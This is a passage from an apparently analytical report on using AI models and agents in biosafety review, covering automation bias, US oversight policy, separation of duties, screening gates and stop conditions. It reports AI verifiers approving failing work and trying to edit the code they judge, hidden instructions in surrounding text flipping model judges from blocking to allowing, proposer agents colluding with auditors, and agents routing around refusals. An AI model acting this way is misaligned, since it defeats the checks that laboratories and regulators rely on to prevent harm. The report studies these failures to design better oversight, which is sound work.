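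One of their reasons is that the right decision depends on the institution. A plan that is safe in a well-funded laboratory with experienced staff may be unsafe in another, and institutions differ in how much risk they will tolerate. This is a good objection to using a model that is given only a protocol, but a weaker one if the model also has the laboratory's training records, inspection reports and floor plan.

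The capability argument is weak in general. Some of the evidence for it comes from early chatbots, including Google's Bard. Hosseini and colleagues also cite preliminary studies in which AI models did better than experienced microbiologists at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. A current model could easily have more information about an unusual bacterium than a committee of five.

Hosseini and colleagues' arguments about authority are stronger, because they would still apply to a more capable model. A committee's outside members speak for the neighbours, who would bear part of the harm from an accident and have not asked a language model to represent them. Someone also has to be accountable for the decision. Hosseini and colleagues therefore want the rules to state that AI cannot vote or count towards a quorum, though they know of no committee that has tried either.

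Writing the application seems to be part of the safety work, because it makes the research team plan for the hazards. The scientist who signs the form also supervises the laboratory, and if a model wrote the section on spills, she may not think about how to handle a spill until one happens.

Hosseini and colleagues add that mistakes in review are harder to correct than mistakes in a published paper, because outsiders never see the application. Outsiders can now learn a little more about reviews, because committees have to post the approved minutes of meetings held since June 2025, according to CITI Program's *NIH Reinforces Transparency in Biosafety Oversight with New IBC Requirements*. But institutions can redact the minutes, which would not necessarily reveal a hazard that nobody at the meeting mentioned.

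#### Favouring other automated systems

The paper also raises the possibility that bias towards other automated systems could lead an AI reviewer to approve their work too readily, for instance when a robot laboratory applies to alter dangerous microbes. Using one company's models to both write and review applications could also create a loop of favourable feedback.

Hosseini and colleagues pose the first of these as a question and offer no measurements. The nearest evidence is indirect, because it shows AI judges favouring themselves rather than machines in general. The judges that Chae and colleagues tested gave higher scores to story ingredients labelled as their own. An application from a robot laboratory is also labelled in a sense, since it has to say that a robot will do the work. A committee could test its AI reviewer by submitting the same harmless proposal twice, once with a technician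 and once with a robot, and changing only the details that depend on who does the work.

Two of the authors, Eisenman and Hosseini, have ties to Advarra, a company that sells biosafety committee services. Eisenman directs its biosafety services and Hosseini sits on its AI Council, according to Eisenman and Hosseini (2026), in *Advarra AI Council Members Participate in a Panel at Northwestern University*. It is unclear which way this would bias them, because Advarra could lose business to AI or save a lot of money by using it.

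### The case for audited review models

Human review is expensive. Nobody seems to have good cost figures for biosafety committees, but Hosseini and colleagues give figures for the ethics boards that review research on people. In a 2023 report, the boards' annual budgets ranged from about $295,000 to $2.5 million, depending on their staff and the number of studies. One leading academic centre told Hosseini and colleagues that its board cost around $4.5 million in 2024. If biosafety committees cost a similar amount, a tool that halved their reading time would be worth having.

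Delays also do harm, including to safety. Reviewing routine cloning experiments leaves a committee less time for proposals that could hurt someone. ABSA International wants simple registration or a quick check for low-risk work and full committee review for dangerous work. An AI model could do some of that sorting.

Studies have found that the quality of human review varies between institutions and even within one. Two laboratories could propose the same experiment and receive different containment levels. Unless the laboratories differ in a relevant way, at least one of those levels would be wrong.

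Hosseini and colleagues describe a proposal by Mann and colleagues to train language models for ethics boards on the boards' own documents, local policies and past decisions. The models would check applications for missing parts, warn of ethical problems, write preliminary reviews and compare them with earlier decisions. People would audit the models and stay involved in the decisions. A biosafety version could flag when a committee assigns a project a lower biosafety level than an identical project received the year before.

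A model trained on past decisions also learns the mistakes in them. If a committee has underestimated the risk from a bacterium for ten years, its model will probably underestimate it too, and comparing the model's assessments with past decisions will not reveal the error. An audit therefore needs some cases with answers that did not come from the committee, such as proposals that outside specialists have assessed.

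The reported results are limited. Kwon and colleagues looked at 42 ChatGPT-based tools for preparing ethics applications. Only four had been trained specifically for the purpose, one of them on a single approved consent form. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh used models from OpenAI and Google to find common errors in animal research applications before human review. On average, at least 80% of the errors the models flagged were real.

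Precision helps estimate how much time staff will waste on false alarms. For a safety reviewer, the miss rate matters more than any other number, and precision doesn't measure it. A system that flags ten errors, eight of them real, has a precision of 80% whether the applications contained eight real errors or 80. It missed none of the real errors in the first case and 90% in the second.

In a survey by ABSA International, one anonymous biosafety professional suggested a national online tool that would take a microbe's properties and return a minimum containment level that nobody at the institution could lower. ABSA International did not adopt the suggestion as a recommendation. Unlike a language model, the tool would use fixed rules that anyone could inspect and test on every listed combination of properties. It would also stop managers from bargaining over the level to save money. But the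 researcher would still enter the properties, and an AI agent that is wrong about the new host would enter the wrong ones.

### How often people catch an AI's mistakes

Putting a person in charge helps only if that person sometimes disagrees with the AI and is right to. Hosseini and colleagues cite papers that journals retracted after authors, editors and reviewers had missed AI-generated errors in them, including a notorious image of an anatomically impossible rat. These examples don't show how often reviewers miss such errors, because the number they caught is unknown.

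In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

The study compared bad advice with good advice, not with no advice, so it may exaggerate the harm done by bad advice. Rating a scan on a standard scale also differs from discussing a proposal in a meeting. Still, these were trained people doing their own job, and when the machine was wrong, more than half of the experts' ratings were wrong too.

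To see what this could mean for a committee, suppose an AI reviewer misses a share q of hazardous proposals, and the person who checks its verdict catches a share c of those misses. The share of hazards that gets past both is

q × (1 − c).

If the AI misses 10% of hazards and the person catches 20% of those, as the least experienced radiologists might, 8% of all hazards get through. At the experts' rate of 46%, 5.4% do. If the reviewer works without seeing the AI's verdict and catches 80%, 2% do. These numbers are borrowed and are not a sound basis for planning a laboratory, but they suggest that *when* a person sees the AI's opinion could matter as much as how good the AI is.

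This supports running the AI check after the human review. The members would write down their own verdict and reasons before looking at the AI's. The AI could still point out what they missed, and they would have less chance to rely on it. However, the committee would save no reading time, which was the main reason for using the AI.

Human approval adds least when the reviewer reads only what the AI chose to include. If a summary leaves out the hazard, even a careful reader will miss it unless they already know enough to ask. Approval also adds little when the reviewer has no time to open the application or no real power to refuse it. Outside members need not be biologists, so they may depend on a readable summary more than anyone else, and in the mammography experiment the least experienced participants followed the wrong advice most often.

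Unaided committees are not reliable either. Ellen Roche died in 2001 after volunteering for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators found that an inadequate search of the literature on the drug's risks was partly to blame, and they faulted both the study's lead researcher and the ethics board. A model that searches decades of papers in a few minutes might have found the warning. A trial with planted hazards could provide a useful comparison between a committee's performance with the model and without it.

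### US policy at the end of 2026

NIH published its draft biosafety policy in August 2026 and took comments until October 19. It planned to release the final version that fall (NIH, 2026), and the new rules would apply six months after that. The earliest they could apply was therefore April 2027, so committees are still working under the old Guidelines.

NIH (2026) compares the two sets of rules. Several of the changes affect how independent a review is:

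| | Current Guidelines | NIH's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Engineered genetic material | Also natural microbes that cause human disease, toxins and prions |
| Approval by one member or a small group | Not allowed | Allowed for listed lower-risk work |
| Lowering a containment level | NIH must approve | The committee decides for moderate-risk microbes, and NIH decides first-time requests for the most dangerous |
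| Incident reports | Public on request | Posted on the institution's website |

The second change makes it easier for an AI agent to end up both doing the work and assessing its safety. Microbes fall into four risk groups, from group 1, which does not normally make healthy adults ill, to group 4. Under the draft, a single committee member could approve work with a genetically modified group 1 microbe. If the AI agent wrongly puts the new bacterium in group 1, the mistake lowers the proposed containment level and sends the application to one reviewer instead of five. That reviewer can refer it to the full committee, but only after noticing that something is wrong.

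Delegated approval can reasonably be defended because the full committee learns of every such approval, and spending less time on safe work leaves more time for riskier work. A committee could keep most of this benefit by having a person confirm the risk group from a source other than the application before choosing between delegated and full review.

NIH's definition of a novel organism gives organisms made with synthetic biology and AI as an example. If such an organism has no recommended containment level, NIH must set one before the committee may approve the work. An AI agent's more ordinary plans, such as moving a gene into a well-known bacterium, get no special treatment.

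The draft also sets a useful default for organisms that combine genetic material from several sources. Reviewers must start by assuming that each piece will do what it did in its original host, and consider whether the pieces could be more dangerous together. This leaves the producer, whether a person or a model, less room for optimism, because a reassuring conclusion needs evidence.

#### Dangerous gain-of-function research

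The US government issued the other policy, on dangerous gain-of-function research, in July 2026. President Trump had ordered it in May 2025. Agencies had until October to set up the new third-party review body and until November to issue guidance, and institutions have until January 2027 to create their own review groups. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that projects NIH had paused since June 2025 would stay suspended until the guidance and review mechanisms were ready.

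Members of the institutional review groups are meant to be free of conflicts of interest, yet they write the risk–benefit assessment and the plan for reducing the risks together with the applicant, and then check at least once a year whether that plan is still adequate. Accountants would call this a self-review threat. The third-party body had no part in writing the plan, so it provides a safeguard before the project is funded. It has no routine role in the yearly checks, although the funding agency must approve changes to the plan.

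The policy's provisions on AI mostly call for monitoring, with the White House science office bringing agencies together to track developments at the overlap of AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) points out that the government did not ban AI from hazardous biological projects. There is also no rule on whether scientists may use AI to decide if the policy covers their own work.

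That decision takes judgement, and even some scientists who want tighter rules worry that the policy's wording is too vague, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). A busy scientist could well ask a model how the wording applies to a given experiment. If that model also designed the experiment, the agency would receive the model's review of its own work under the scientist's signature. The scientist would remain legally responsible and could be banned from federal life-science funding for up to five years, which at least gives them a strong reason to check the model's answer.

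### Disclosing that an AI helped

A committee can guard against these problems only if it knows that an AI was involved. *Governing synthetic biology and artificial intelligence (AI) convergence* (Masisi, Amougou and colleagues, 2026) reviewed biosafety laws, institutional mandates and review guidance in selected African countries, including South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. None explicitly required applicants to disclose that AI had helped design an organism or plan an experiment. Most of the laws apply only once there is physical material to regulate.

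They reviewed documents, not committee meetings, so some committees may still ask about the use of AI. The gap is not unique to Africa. NIH's draft has a long list of the lead scientist's responsibilities, but it does not include disclosing the use of AI.

Hosseini and colleagues suggest attaching the AI's output to the application whenever it did more than define terms, correct grammar or make the text more readable. A biosafety committee would benefit most from knowing which model the scientist used and whether it chose the organism, identified the hazards or proposed the containment level. The committee could then avoid using the same model for its own review and would know which sections to work out from scratch. A yes/no box for AI use would soon be uninformative because nearly everyone would tick yes.

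A biosafety committee could lack the expertise to understand what an applicant discloses, even if the disclosure is complete. Masisi and colleagues found that biosafety training concentrates on microbes and containment, and that few specialists can assess both molecular biology and AI systems.

Disclosure also depends on honesty. In September 2026, Anthropic reported disrupting five cases in which people may have used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of these cases, researchers wanted help with gain-of-function work on dangerous viruses. Anthropic linked such efforts to state actors who routinely get around its access controls. Such actors are unlikely to fill in a university's form accurately.

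Anthropic concluded that AI companies will need signals from institutions to establish which users are legitimate. A biosafety committee's approval could be one such signal. A model might refuse detailed help with a sensitive experiment until the user shows that a committee has approved it, so that the committee's review comes before the AI's contribution. This safeguard would depend heavily on the approval, though, and a committee that had only signed off on an AI's summary would be vouching for work it had not examined.

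### Review before a biological AI model exists

Biosafety committees review experiments, but some of the risk arises earlier, when developers train AI models on biological data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) propose reviewing the most worrying of these models before anyone builds them.

A model would need review if it is reasonably expected to have a dangerous capability, such as predicting how a virus could evade immunity, or if its training uses sensitive data. Data would count as sensitive if it falls in any of the top four levels of a proposed five-level classification. Reviewers would assess the risks and benefits separately, combine the results and recommend proportionate precautions, which could include leaving some data out of the training or restricting who can use the finished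 model.

The case for early review is strong for narrow models, because their developers usually know what they are trying to make. Early review is also the last chance to choose from all the possible precautions. Many developers publish their models' weights, and after that they cannot take them back or add safeguards that users can't avoid. Hanke and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,100 biological AI models, which found that fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse.

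The government's 2024 policy recommended voluntary reviews for computational models that directly enable the design of especially dangerous agents. The July 2026 policy that replaced it has no such recommendation.

A weakness of the proposal is that the lead scientist at a university would flag the need for a review, so the producer would again decide whether it needs an assessor. At a company, the internal ethics board that sets the requirements would answer to the same management as the developers. Basing the trigger on training data helps, because it is easier to establish which files were used than what a scientist should have expected. Funding bodies could also demand a review when they consider a grant, and they have less reason to want any particular model to go ahead.

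When reviewers weigh risks against benefits, the neutral threshold, B/H, applies again. If a developer persuades them that a model will do twice as much good, they should accept twice the probability of harm. An inflated estimate of the benefit therefore helps the developer as much as a low estimate of the risk, and is probably harder to disprove before the model exists. Hanke and colleagues do not offer a scoring system, and they acknowledge that risk assessments are subjective. They want reviews to be voluntary at first, and to become mandatory only if they prove useful and practical, and only for models that could contribute to a pandemic.

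The proposal would cover some of the specialised tools that laboratory agents use, but it is not meant for the general-purpose models that act as those agents. Hanke and colleagues see testing and built-in safeguards as the main way to control these models, because the models' biological abilities can emerge unintentionally. An agent could still combine several tools that had each passed review into a plan that no reviewer had considered, and the biosafety committee would have to catch that plan when the application arrived.

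## Separating the system that proposes from those that assess, approve and carry out

Separation of duties means dividing a task so that no single party can propose, approve and carry out a dangerous step. Computer security has used the principle for half a century. A laboratory can apply it to AI agents with few changes, but the party checking a step must be able to catch what the party proposing it missed.

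### The principle in computer security

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder gave a classic statement of the principle in their 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, excerpted in Levchenko's (2017) lecture slides, *CSE 127*. They argue that a lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people or programs can hold the keys. Then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to defeat it. Their examples include bank safe-deposit boxes and a nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command.

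If hazardous work requires two approvals, they must not both come from copies of the same model, because an argument that fools one copy will probably fool the other.

Three of the paper's other principles matter for laboratory agents. "Least privilege" gives each program only the permissions its job requires. "Complete mediation" means checking every access and being sceptical of shortcuts that reuse the result of an earlier check. AutoDNA's scheduler is such a shortcut, because it can move a checked procedure to another instrument and adjust the code. "Fail-safe defaults" means refusing access unless there is a positive reason to allow it. A fault in a system that works this way usually makes it refuse something it should have allowed, and somebody complains. Most hazard screening instead looks for reasons to refuse, so a fault lets through something it should have stopped, possibly without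 anyone noticing.

In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson argued that businesses care more about whether their records are true than whether they are secret. The University of Cambridge's *Commercial Security* explains that Clark and Wilson relied on separation of function, which stops any one person from carrying out certain sequences of tasks alone. They also relied on being able to count the stock in a warehouse and compare it with the computer's figure. A laboratory could similarly check an agent's log by counting the vials in the freezer.

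Separation of duties is now control AC-5 in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of safeguards from the US standards agency NIST. According to STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, an organisation must document the duties it separates and set access permissions to match. The staff who manage access should not also manage the audit. NIST aims to reduce the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", so the control offers less protection against two parties who cooperate, and it does little about two parties who make the same honest mistake.

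### Dividing up the protein experiment

In the example of the protein-making bacterium, a laboratory could divide the work like this:

| Party | What it controls | What it cannot do | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning agent | The plan | Change the hazard criteria, approve the plan or operate the robot | Each version of the plan, with its sources |
| Biosafety office | The hazard criteria | Publish a change that only one person has seen | Dated versions, with author and approver |
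| Separate assessor | The findings on hazards | Edit the plan | The containment level it recommends, with reasons |
| Biosafety committee | The approval | Alter the plan after approving it | A signed approval of one version |
| Control software | The equipment permissions | Run a plan without a matching approval | Every operation and every refusal |

Suppose the agent proposes level 1. The assessor looks up the host in a source the agent did not use, finds that the host can infect people with weak immune systems, and recommends level 2. The agent revises the plan, and the committee approves the revision. The control software then confirms that it has received the approved plan and starts the robot. Someone with no role in these steps keeps the log.

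The approval has to apply to one exact plan. *L3M* (2026), a system for running software agents, ties each approval to the exact contents of a program, and no single party can both write and run that program. If the agent later changed the host, or even one volume, the approval would no longer match and the robot would not start. An agent in L3M can pass permissions to the agents it creates but can never grant itself any.

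Hazard criteria are easy to overlook when separating these roles. If the agent can edit the definition of a level 1 organism, it can get the new host approved without persuading anyone. *ContextNest* (2026), a system that manages the documents AI agents may rely on, would prevent this. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote, even if they are a reviewer. The system enforces this rule at the point where a document changes status, so altering the user interface does not bypass it.

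*Proof of Execution* (2026) makes a similar argument about records. Unless planning, authorising, acting and recording are separated, the planner can also become the executor, and nothing independent then confirms its log. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), software outside the model classifies each proposed action as authorised, denied or in need of approval, and records the proposal and the decision in all three cases. The agent is not allowed to get around a refusal by using another tool or asking another agent. Developers also test that the system halts before anything happens, so that they don't first find out whether it does when a halt is needed.

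### Telling a model its role is not enough

A developer can assign roles by writing them into the models' instructions or by giving each model different permissions. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on software tasks. A planner read the full requirements, an executor changed the code, and a verifier decided whether the result was acceptable. In the version with different permissions, each ran in its own sealed environment with only the files and tools its role needed.

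Teams solved about the same share of tasks whether permissions or only instructions separated the roles. But verifiers tried to edit the code they were judging 256 times with instructions alone, compared with 72 times with permissions. The success rate did not reveal that verifiers were starting to do the producer's work.

Verifiers judged poorly even when separation was enforced. In a larger set of runs with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, they approved 49.4% of the submissions that failed an automatic check. Counting the many runs that ended without a verdict as stopped work lowers the figure to 22.3%. Some verifiers never looked at the evidence, and others repeated the executor's claim that it had finished. The models in this set were small, so stronger ones would presumably do better.

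In a separate experiment, removing the verifier raised the team's average score by 5.5 points. This is a fair argument against verifiers when the aim is to finish more work, since a bad verifier can disrupt good work. It is a much weaker argument when the aim is safety, because every failure goes through if nobody checks the work.

### Four ways to separate the assessor

A laboratory can separate its assessor from the producer by context, by model, by vendor or by organisation:

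| Separation | What it removes | What it leaves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new context | Most of the bias towards its own work, and the producer's arguments if nobody pastes them in | Every gap in the model's knowledge | A second reading of the plan, and some useful background |
| Another model from the same developer | Some individual slips | Gaps from shared training, and the developer's interest in a good result | Running and testing a second model |
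| Another vendor's model | The first developer's stake in the verdict, and a few more shared mistakes | Most shared mistakes, and the laboratory's interest in speed | A second contract, and another company that sees confidential plans |
| Another organisation | The producer's management's control over the assessor's budget, deadline and job | Shared mistakes if both sides use similar models or databases, and some dependence if the producer pays | Fees, delay and less knowledge of the laboratory |

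Assessing the work in a new context is the cheapest improvement and probably the best value, given how much of the self-attribution bias it removed in the code experiments. Switching to another vendor's model improves accuracy less than its price suggests, because in Kohli's panel the mistakes of models from different families were only slightly less similar than those of models from the same family. Mixing vendors does not always cost more, though. In one TeamBench comparison, a team with a Google planner and two Anthropic models solved 26.7% of the tasks for about $21, while an all-Anthropic team solved 22.7% for about $40. The detailed rankings changed from run to run, so this is weak evidence for any particular mixture.

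With any of these separations, the assessor can still rely on the same out-of-date database as the agent. Giving the assessor a different source of information may therefore help more than any separation in the table.

### BioFirewall

Biosecurity controls have mostly worked at two points. An AI model can refuse a dangerous request, and a company that makes DNA to order can screen the sequences customers send. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) adds a gate between these points, at the stage where software designs a change to the human genome.

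The gate receives the plan as a structured form and allows it, flags it for review or refuses it. It checks what the plan would insert, where in the genome it would go, the type of edit, whether children could inherit it, and how large the change is. A DNA manufacturer cannot detect some of these hazards because it sees only the ordered sequence and does not know where it will end up. In past gene therapy trials, for example, inserted genes activated nearby cancer genes and caused leukaemia.

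An allowed plan gets a signed "passport", and in the reference set-up the order cannot go on to synthesis without one. Each passport is valid only for the design it was issued for. An additional warning sign can never make the overall verdict more lenient, and no level of user access overrides a refusal.

#### The test on 200 sequences

The main measurement covers only the first of the five checks, which screens the protein that a plan would insert. Ali and colleagues tested their classifier on 200 protein sequences, 100 of them safe stand-ins for dangerous toxins and 100 harmless. With the threshold set to give a false-positive rate of 1%, the classifier detected 63 of the stand-ins. A conventional method that looks for similarity to known sequences detected 23.

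Language models did worse than the classifier on the same sequences. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-next-80b approved nearly all the toxin stand-ins they judged. DeepSeek-v4-flash detected 54 of the 100 stand-ins if its missing answers count as approvals, but it also flagged 12 harmless sequences. At that false-positive rate, the classifier detected all 100.

Claude Opus 4.8 gave no verdict on 71 of the stand-ins and 18 of the harmless sequences. If these refusals count as warnings, it detected 82% of the stand-ins, with a false-positive rate of 18%. If they are left out, it detected only 38% of the stand-ins it judged. The refusals were clearly some evidence of danger, but a laboratory could not tell whether Opus had recognised a toxin or just refused because the subject was sensitive.

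In a larger run, Haiku passed all 482 toxin stand-ins and gave specific reasons, often describing the proteins as part of the body's natural defences. Many of the stand-ins do have a similar shape to defensive proteins. The models' fluent explanations would make their mistakes harder for a busy reviewer to catch.

#### How far to trust the result

The 63% comes from a separate classifier that Ali and colleagues tested but did not connect to the released software. The gate in that software uses a smaller model and a simpler comparison, so the figure does not describe it. They also acknowledge that 100 harmless sequences are too few to establish a false-positive rate of 1%. A screen that flagged none of them could still have a true rate of almost 3%.

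On a larger set of 844 sequences, which included these 200, the classifier detected 72% at a false-positive rate of about 1.1%, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 43% to 89%. A simple test based only on each protein's amino acid proportions detected 56%. Much of the classifier's success might therefore come from relying on these proportions, which would fail on a toxin with an ordinary composition.

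Ali and colleagues also report that BioFirewall refused none of 288 legitimate plans. This is weaker evidence than 288 independent plans would be, because 280 of them were the same plan with a different gene name. If the plans were independent, the true refusal rate would probably be below about 1%, but if only the three templates behind them count as independent, it could be as high as 63%. To their credit, the researchers published both figures.

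BioFirewall has a clear advantage over a language model as a judge because it discards the free text around a plan before deciding, so that text cannot sway its decision. Hidden instructions in such text changed the verdicts of two openly available language models from blocking to allowing in three to five of every six trials, though one leading model resisted all 22 attempts. But BioFirewall still depends on receiving an accurate structured plan. Ali and colleagues do not defend the step that turns a request into that plan, so if the planning agent fills it in incorrectly, BioFirewall will assess the wrong plan.

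BioFirewall's own duties are not fully separated either. The team that built it also built PEN-STACK, the main design tool it supervises, and BioFirewall reuses some of PEN-STACK's safety code, so a fault in that code could affect both. In the released version, the screening process also holds the key that signs passports, and whoever administers the log can rewrite it. The researchers disclose all this and say that a real deployment must keep the key outside the screening process. They also say that catching a rewrite by the administrator would require publishing the log's latest fingerprint elsewhere, for example in a store held by a second party. Anthropic's Claude, an AI model, wrote the source code to the researchers' specifications. Because BioFirewall is meant to supervise AI agents, this is another reason for someone else to test it.

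BioFirewall covers edits to the human genome, so it would not determine the containment level in the protein example. A harmless protein could also pass a check on the protein alone, even if its host is infectious.

### The burden of false alarms

Even a gate that performed as well as the test classifier would, like Claude's self-assessment, mostly flag harmless work if real hazards are rare. Suppose 10,000 plans arrive and 10 are hazardous. With a detection rate of 0.63 and a false-positive rate of 0.01:

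- hazardous plans flagged: 0.63 × 10 = 6.3
- harmless plans flagged: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9
- share of flags that are real: 6.3 / (6.3 + 99.9) ≈ 6%.

The gate misses about four hazardous plans. A reviewer who needs an hour for each flagged plan spends about 106 hours finding the other six, or more than 17 hours for each. That is a reasonable amount of time to spend preventing a serious accident. But the work is dull, and a reviewer who approved every flagged plan without reading it would be right 94% of the time.

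The conventional method, with its detection rate of 0.23, would catch two of the ten hazardous plans and raise about 100 false alarms, as many as the better classifier. Only about 2% of its flags would be correct. If the better classifier's actual false-positive rate were 3%, its false alarms would triple to about 300, and only about 2% of its flags would be correct too.

If the threshold were lowered to give a false-positive rate of 12%, at which the classifier detected every toxin stand-in in the test, the gate would catch all ten hazardous plans but also flag about 1,200 harmless ones. The laboratory would carry out roughly 300 extra reviews for each additional hazard it found. That would be worthwhile if the hazard were an outbreak, but not if it were a ruined batch of protein.

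Sorting the plans first is a better way to reduce the burden. If a simple rule could send 1,000 of the 10,000 plans to the gate without missing any hazardous ones, there would be only about 10 false alarms, and 39% of the flagged plans would be hazardous. Such a rule is hard to find. The producer must not decide which plans are low-risk, because it would then control whether its plans reach the gate.

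These figures all depend on the assumption that one plan in a thousand is hazardous, and no one has measured that share for AI-designed experiments.

### An independent overseer for cloud laboratories

Cloud laboratories carry out experiments that customers order over the internet. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026) argues that the risk of misuse is concentrated where capable agents are connected to these laboratories, because automation that makes work easier for legitimate researchers also makes it easier for others. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. King led the development of Adam, which he describes as the first machine to make scientific discoveries by running its own cycles of experiments.

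*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes an AI overseer separate from the agent that orders a genetic sequence. The overseer would predict the structure and likely effects of what the sequence makes. If the predicted danger exceeded a set threshold, the order would stop automatically and people at the institution would review it. This could catch a new design that does not resemble anything on a list of known threats.

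The proposal has the right structure, since the agent could not talk the laboratory into continuing. But it is only a proposal, and the researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, identify two weaknesses. Someone could tailor a design to evade the overseer's predictions, so they recommend using several models and updating them continually. People could also take their orders elsewhere, including to small machines outside any supervised laboratory. For these machines, the researchers suggest hardware controls that require a signed permission from a certified source.

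Because different models share many mistakes, it would be safer to combine AI predictions with fixed rules and human specialists. False alarms have to be accounted for here too, since a cloud laboratory that receives thousands of orders a day would need enough reviewers for the orders the overseer stops, and would lose money while each order waited.

#### Stopping the producer from choosing its assessor

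Tomašev and colleagues also worry that an agent that proposes ideas might collude with the agents that audit them. They discuss this in the context of replication, where proposer and auditor could agree to confirm a false finding and split the payment, but a safety assessor could be open to similar deals. They recommend assigning auditors at random and hiding the proposer's identity and the other auditors' work from each auditor. An agent caught colluding would lose its permissions and the money its institution had deposited.

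Assigning assessors at random is useful even without collusion, because it stops a laboratory from choosing the most lenient one. Hiding the proposer's identity is harder with AI, since a model may recognise text it wrote.

### Stop conditions

An approval given at the start does not cover everything an automated laboratory may do later. Stop conditions, which halt an experiment for review, can cover some of these later actions, and GovAI includes them in one of its four priorities. Another priority is a shared registry of accidents and near misses involving AI and biology, which would help people choose sensible stop conditions. Chan and colleagues also want safeguards assessed before research begins and reviewed throughout the project.

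One kind of trigger would respond to physical problems, such as a failed air filter or growth where nothing should be growing. Another would respond when the agent departs from the approved plan. In the protein example, the committee might approve one host, a range of temperatures and a maximum volume. The agent could then adjust the recipe within those limits every few hours without asking, but using a second host would stop the experiment. This partly settles how far a system like AutoDNA may depart from its original plan before it needs a new approval.

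*Safe-SDL* (2026) describes a strict version for automated biology laboratories, in which unsafe conditions suspend all activity until they are fixed. Its safety system also records how the laboratory handled each biological material. Suspending everything is simple and reliable, but it may ruin unrelated experiments, and staff who lose a week's work to a faulty sensor will be tempted to make the shutdown less sensitive. Some experiments are also dangerous to leave half finished, so stopping has to mean moving to a safe state that people have worked out in advance.

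The agent should not be able to edit the stop conditions or restart the work, because either ability would let it decide for itself whether the work continues. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults implies that the robot should also stop when the monitoring system doesn't respond, since a missing response doesn't show that the work is safe.

### Lost context, delay and fragmented plans

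Besides adding expense, separation usually leaves the assessor knowing less about the work than the agent that planned it. In TeamBench, the planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in what the executors did. The second figure is a lower bound, because an executor can act on a point without repeating the words. Still, a lot of information evidently got lost between the roles.

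For the new bacterium, the assessor might not know that the laboratory uses a weakened strain, and could demand a higher containment level than the work needs. The laboratory can reduce this problem by giving the assessor the original documents, such as the strain record and the staff's training records, without the agent's argument for level 1. The assessor would then have most of the useful context with less of the persuasion. It could also ask questions, with the answers going into the record.

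The second drawback is delay. If the gate flags 106 of 10,000 plans and each flag takes a week to resolve, the average delay is less than two hours per plan, but about 100 harmless projects each lose a full week. The same projects may be delayed each time if the gate consistently misclassifies one type of ordinary work as dangerous. Urgent work would need a faster human review, which a laboratory should agree on before an emergency, while nobody is pressing for a particular answer.

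The third drawback, and the hardest to deal with, is that an outside assessor may see only part of a plan, and parts that look harmless separately can be hazardous together. A plan may be split up by accident, when several agents share the work, or deliberately, to avoid scrutiny. BioFirewall includes a monitor that considers a series of requests together. It caught all 120 test cases that the researchers built for it, with no false alarms in the main run. They designed those cases to exercise the monitor's two main functions, so the result shows that the functions work but is little evidence of how the monitor would handle methods nobody anticipated. A monitor at one company also has no access to a customer's orders from another unless the two companies share that information, which both may regard as a trade secret.

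The agent may be the only party that sees the whole plan, which is a good reason to keep self-review, provided that it can only add caution. An agent should be able to stop its own plan or ask for a higher containment level, but its approval should never release something that the outside gate has held. Anthropic's self-assessment has a similar role when it sends conversations to people for review. Ali and colleagues also want both self-review and outside review. In their design, PEN-STACK screens its own designs before BioFirewall does.

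Adding self-review to the gate could catch many more hazardous plans. Suppose self-review misses 30% of them and the gate misses 37%. If their misses are unrelated, only 11% get past both, so together they catch about nine hazardous plans in ten, compared with about six for the gate alone. If the correlation between their misses is 0.5, they catch about eight. The gate should reach its verdict without using the agent's, and preferably before seeing it, because otherwise the correlation will rise. Two checks also produce more false alarms. If self-review independently flags 1% of harmless plans, reviewers will have almost twice as many to read.

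### Giving two parties opposite tasks

So far the assessor has been neutral, with the job of finding out how dangerous the work is. A laboratory could instead appoint one agent to argue for less containment and another to argue for more. *Advocates* (1999), a paper by the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole, explains why courts and other institutions rely on people who argue for one side, and when this works better than using a neutral assessor.

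Suppose the default is level 2. There may be evidence for lowering it to 1, evidence for raising it to 3, both or neither. If both kinds turn up, they cancel out and the laboratory keeps level 2. Searching for either kind takes effort K and succeeds with probability x. The laboratory cannot observe how hard anyone searched, so it can base rewards only on the final decision.

If one agent has both tasks and the laboratory gives it a reward R whenever the level changes, the agent has a reason to stop looking once it has found evidence for lowering the level. Further searching can only cancel that evidence and leave the level where it was. Rewarding the agent when the level stays the same does not help, because it could then earn the reward by doing nothing.

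The incentive is weak even if the agent must plan both searches in advance. With one search, the level changes with probability x. With two, it changes when exactly one search succeeds, which has probability 2x(1 − x). The second search is therefore worth making only if

x(1 − 2x)R ≥ K.

Now give the tasks to two agents and reward each only when the decision goes its way. While the other agent is searching, each has a probability x(1 − x) of winning if it searches and no chance if it does not. It will search if

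x(1 − x)R ≥ K.

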